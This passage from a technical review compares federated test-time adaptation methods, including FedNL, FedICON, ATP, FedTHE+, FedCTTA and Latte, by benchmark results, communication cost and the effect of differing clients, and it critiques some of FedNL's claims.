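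Chen and colleagues divided MMLU, a collection of exam questions, among five clients by subject. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, FedNL averaged 58.9%, compared with 58.7% for the best competing method and 58.0% for federated averaging. It did better on mathematics and computing but worse on law and ethics. In a harder test, each of seven clients had to find a different kind of fact in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. FedNL found 29.7% of the facts, compared with 28.6% for the best competing method and 18.3% for federated averaging.

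These leads over the best competitors are small, and the paper is a preprint. Chen and colleagues claim that FedNL can adapt to kinds of data that were absent from training, but they tested it only on new examples from clients that had taken part in training. They also claim that it sends about 350 times less data than federated averaging, but that figure counts only the memory's roughly 33,000 parameters. In their description of the algorithm, clients also send adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model but together are much larger than the memory. The memory does stay the same size as the text gets longer, whereas an ordinary language model's memory grows.

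### What clients share, when and at what cost

| Method | What clients send | When they send it | Main cost during use | Role of differing clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedICON (2023) | Encoder and classifier weights | Training | Gradient steps on test images | Better starting model for unseen digits |
| ATP (2023) | One rate per module, once the shared model is trained | Training | One gradient step per batch | Better rates if they differ in the way new clients will |
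| FedTHE+ (2022) | Model weights and average features | Training | Choosing a weight and tuning the network for each image | Global head covers classes the client lacks |
| FedCTTA (2025) | Whole adapted model | Every round of use | Communication | Harm under plain averaging, mostly avoided by weighting |
| Latte (2025) | One summary vector per class | Occasionally during use | Very small | Harm on three of four datasets with one shared memory; help comes from similar clients |
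| FedNL (2026) | Rules for updating a memory, and probably adapters | Training | Updating a fixed-size memory | Small gains for participating clients; new clients untested |

Differences between clients tend to help when clients are training a model or learning how to adapt it, because a future shift may resemble one of those differences. The same differences tend to hurt when clients merge what they have learned about their current images, because a correction for one hospital's scanner can be wrong for another's.

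These six methods have not been compared under the same conditions, so the table does not rank them. Rajib and colleagues describe FedICON as too demanding for small devices and criticise ATP for assuming that a client's data stay the same during use, but their experiments do not include FedICON, ATP or FedTHE+. FedCTTA and Latte also start from networks trained outside the federation. Their results therefore show how differences between clients affect cooperation during use, but not whether a federation with more varied training clients would produce a model that adapts better.
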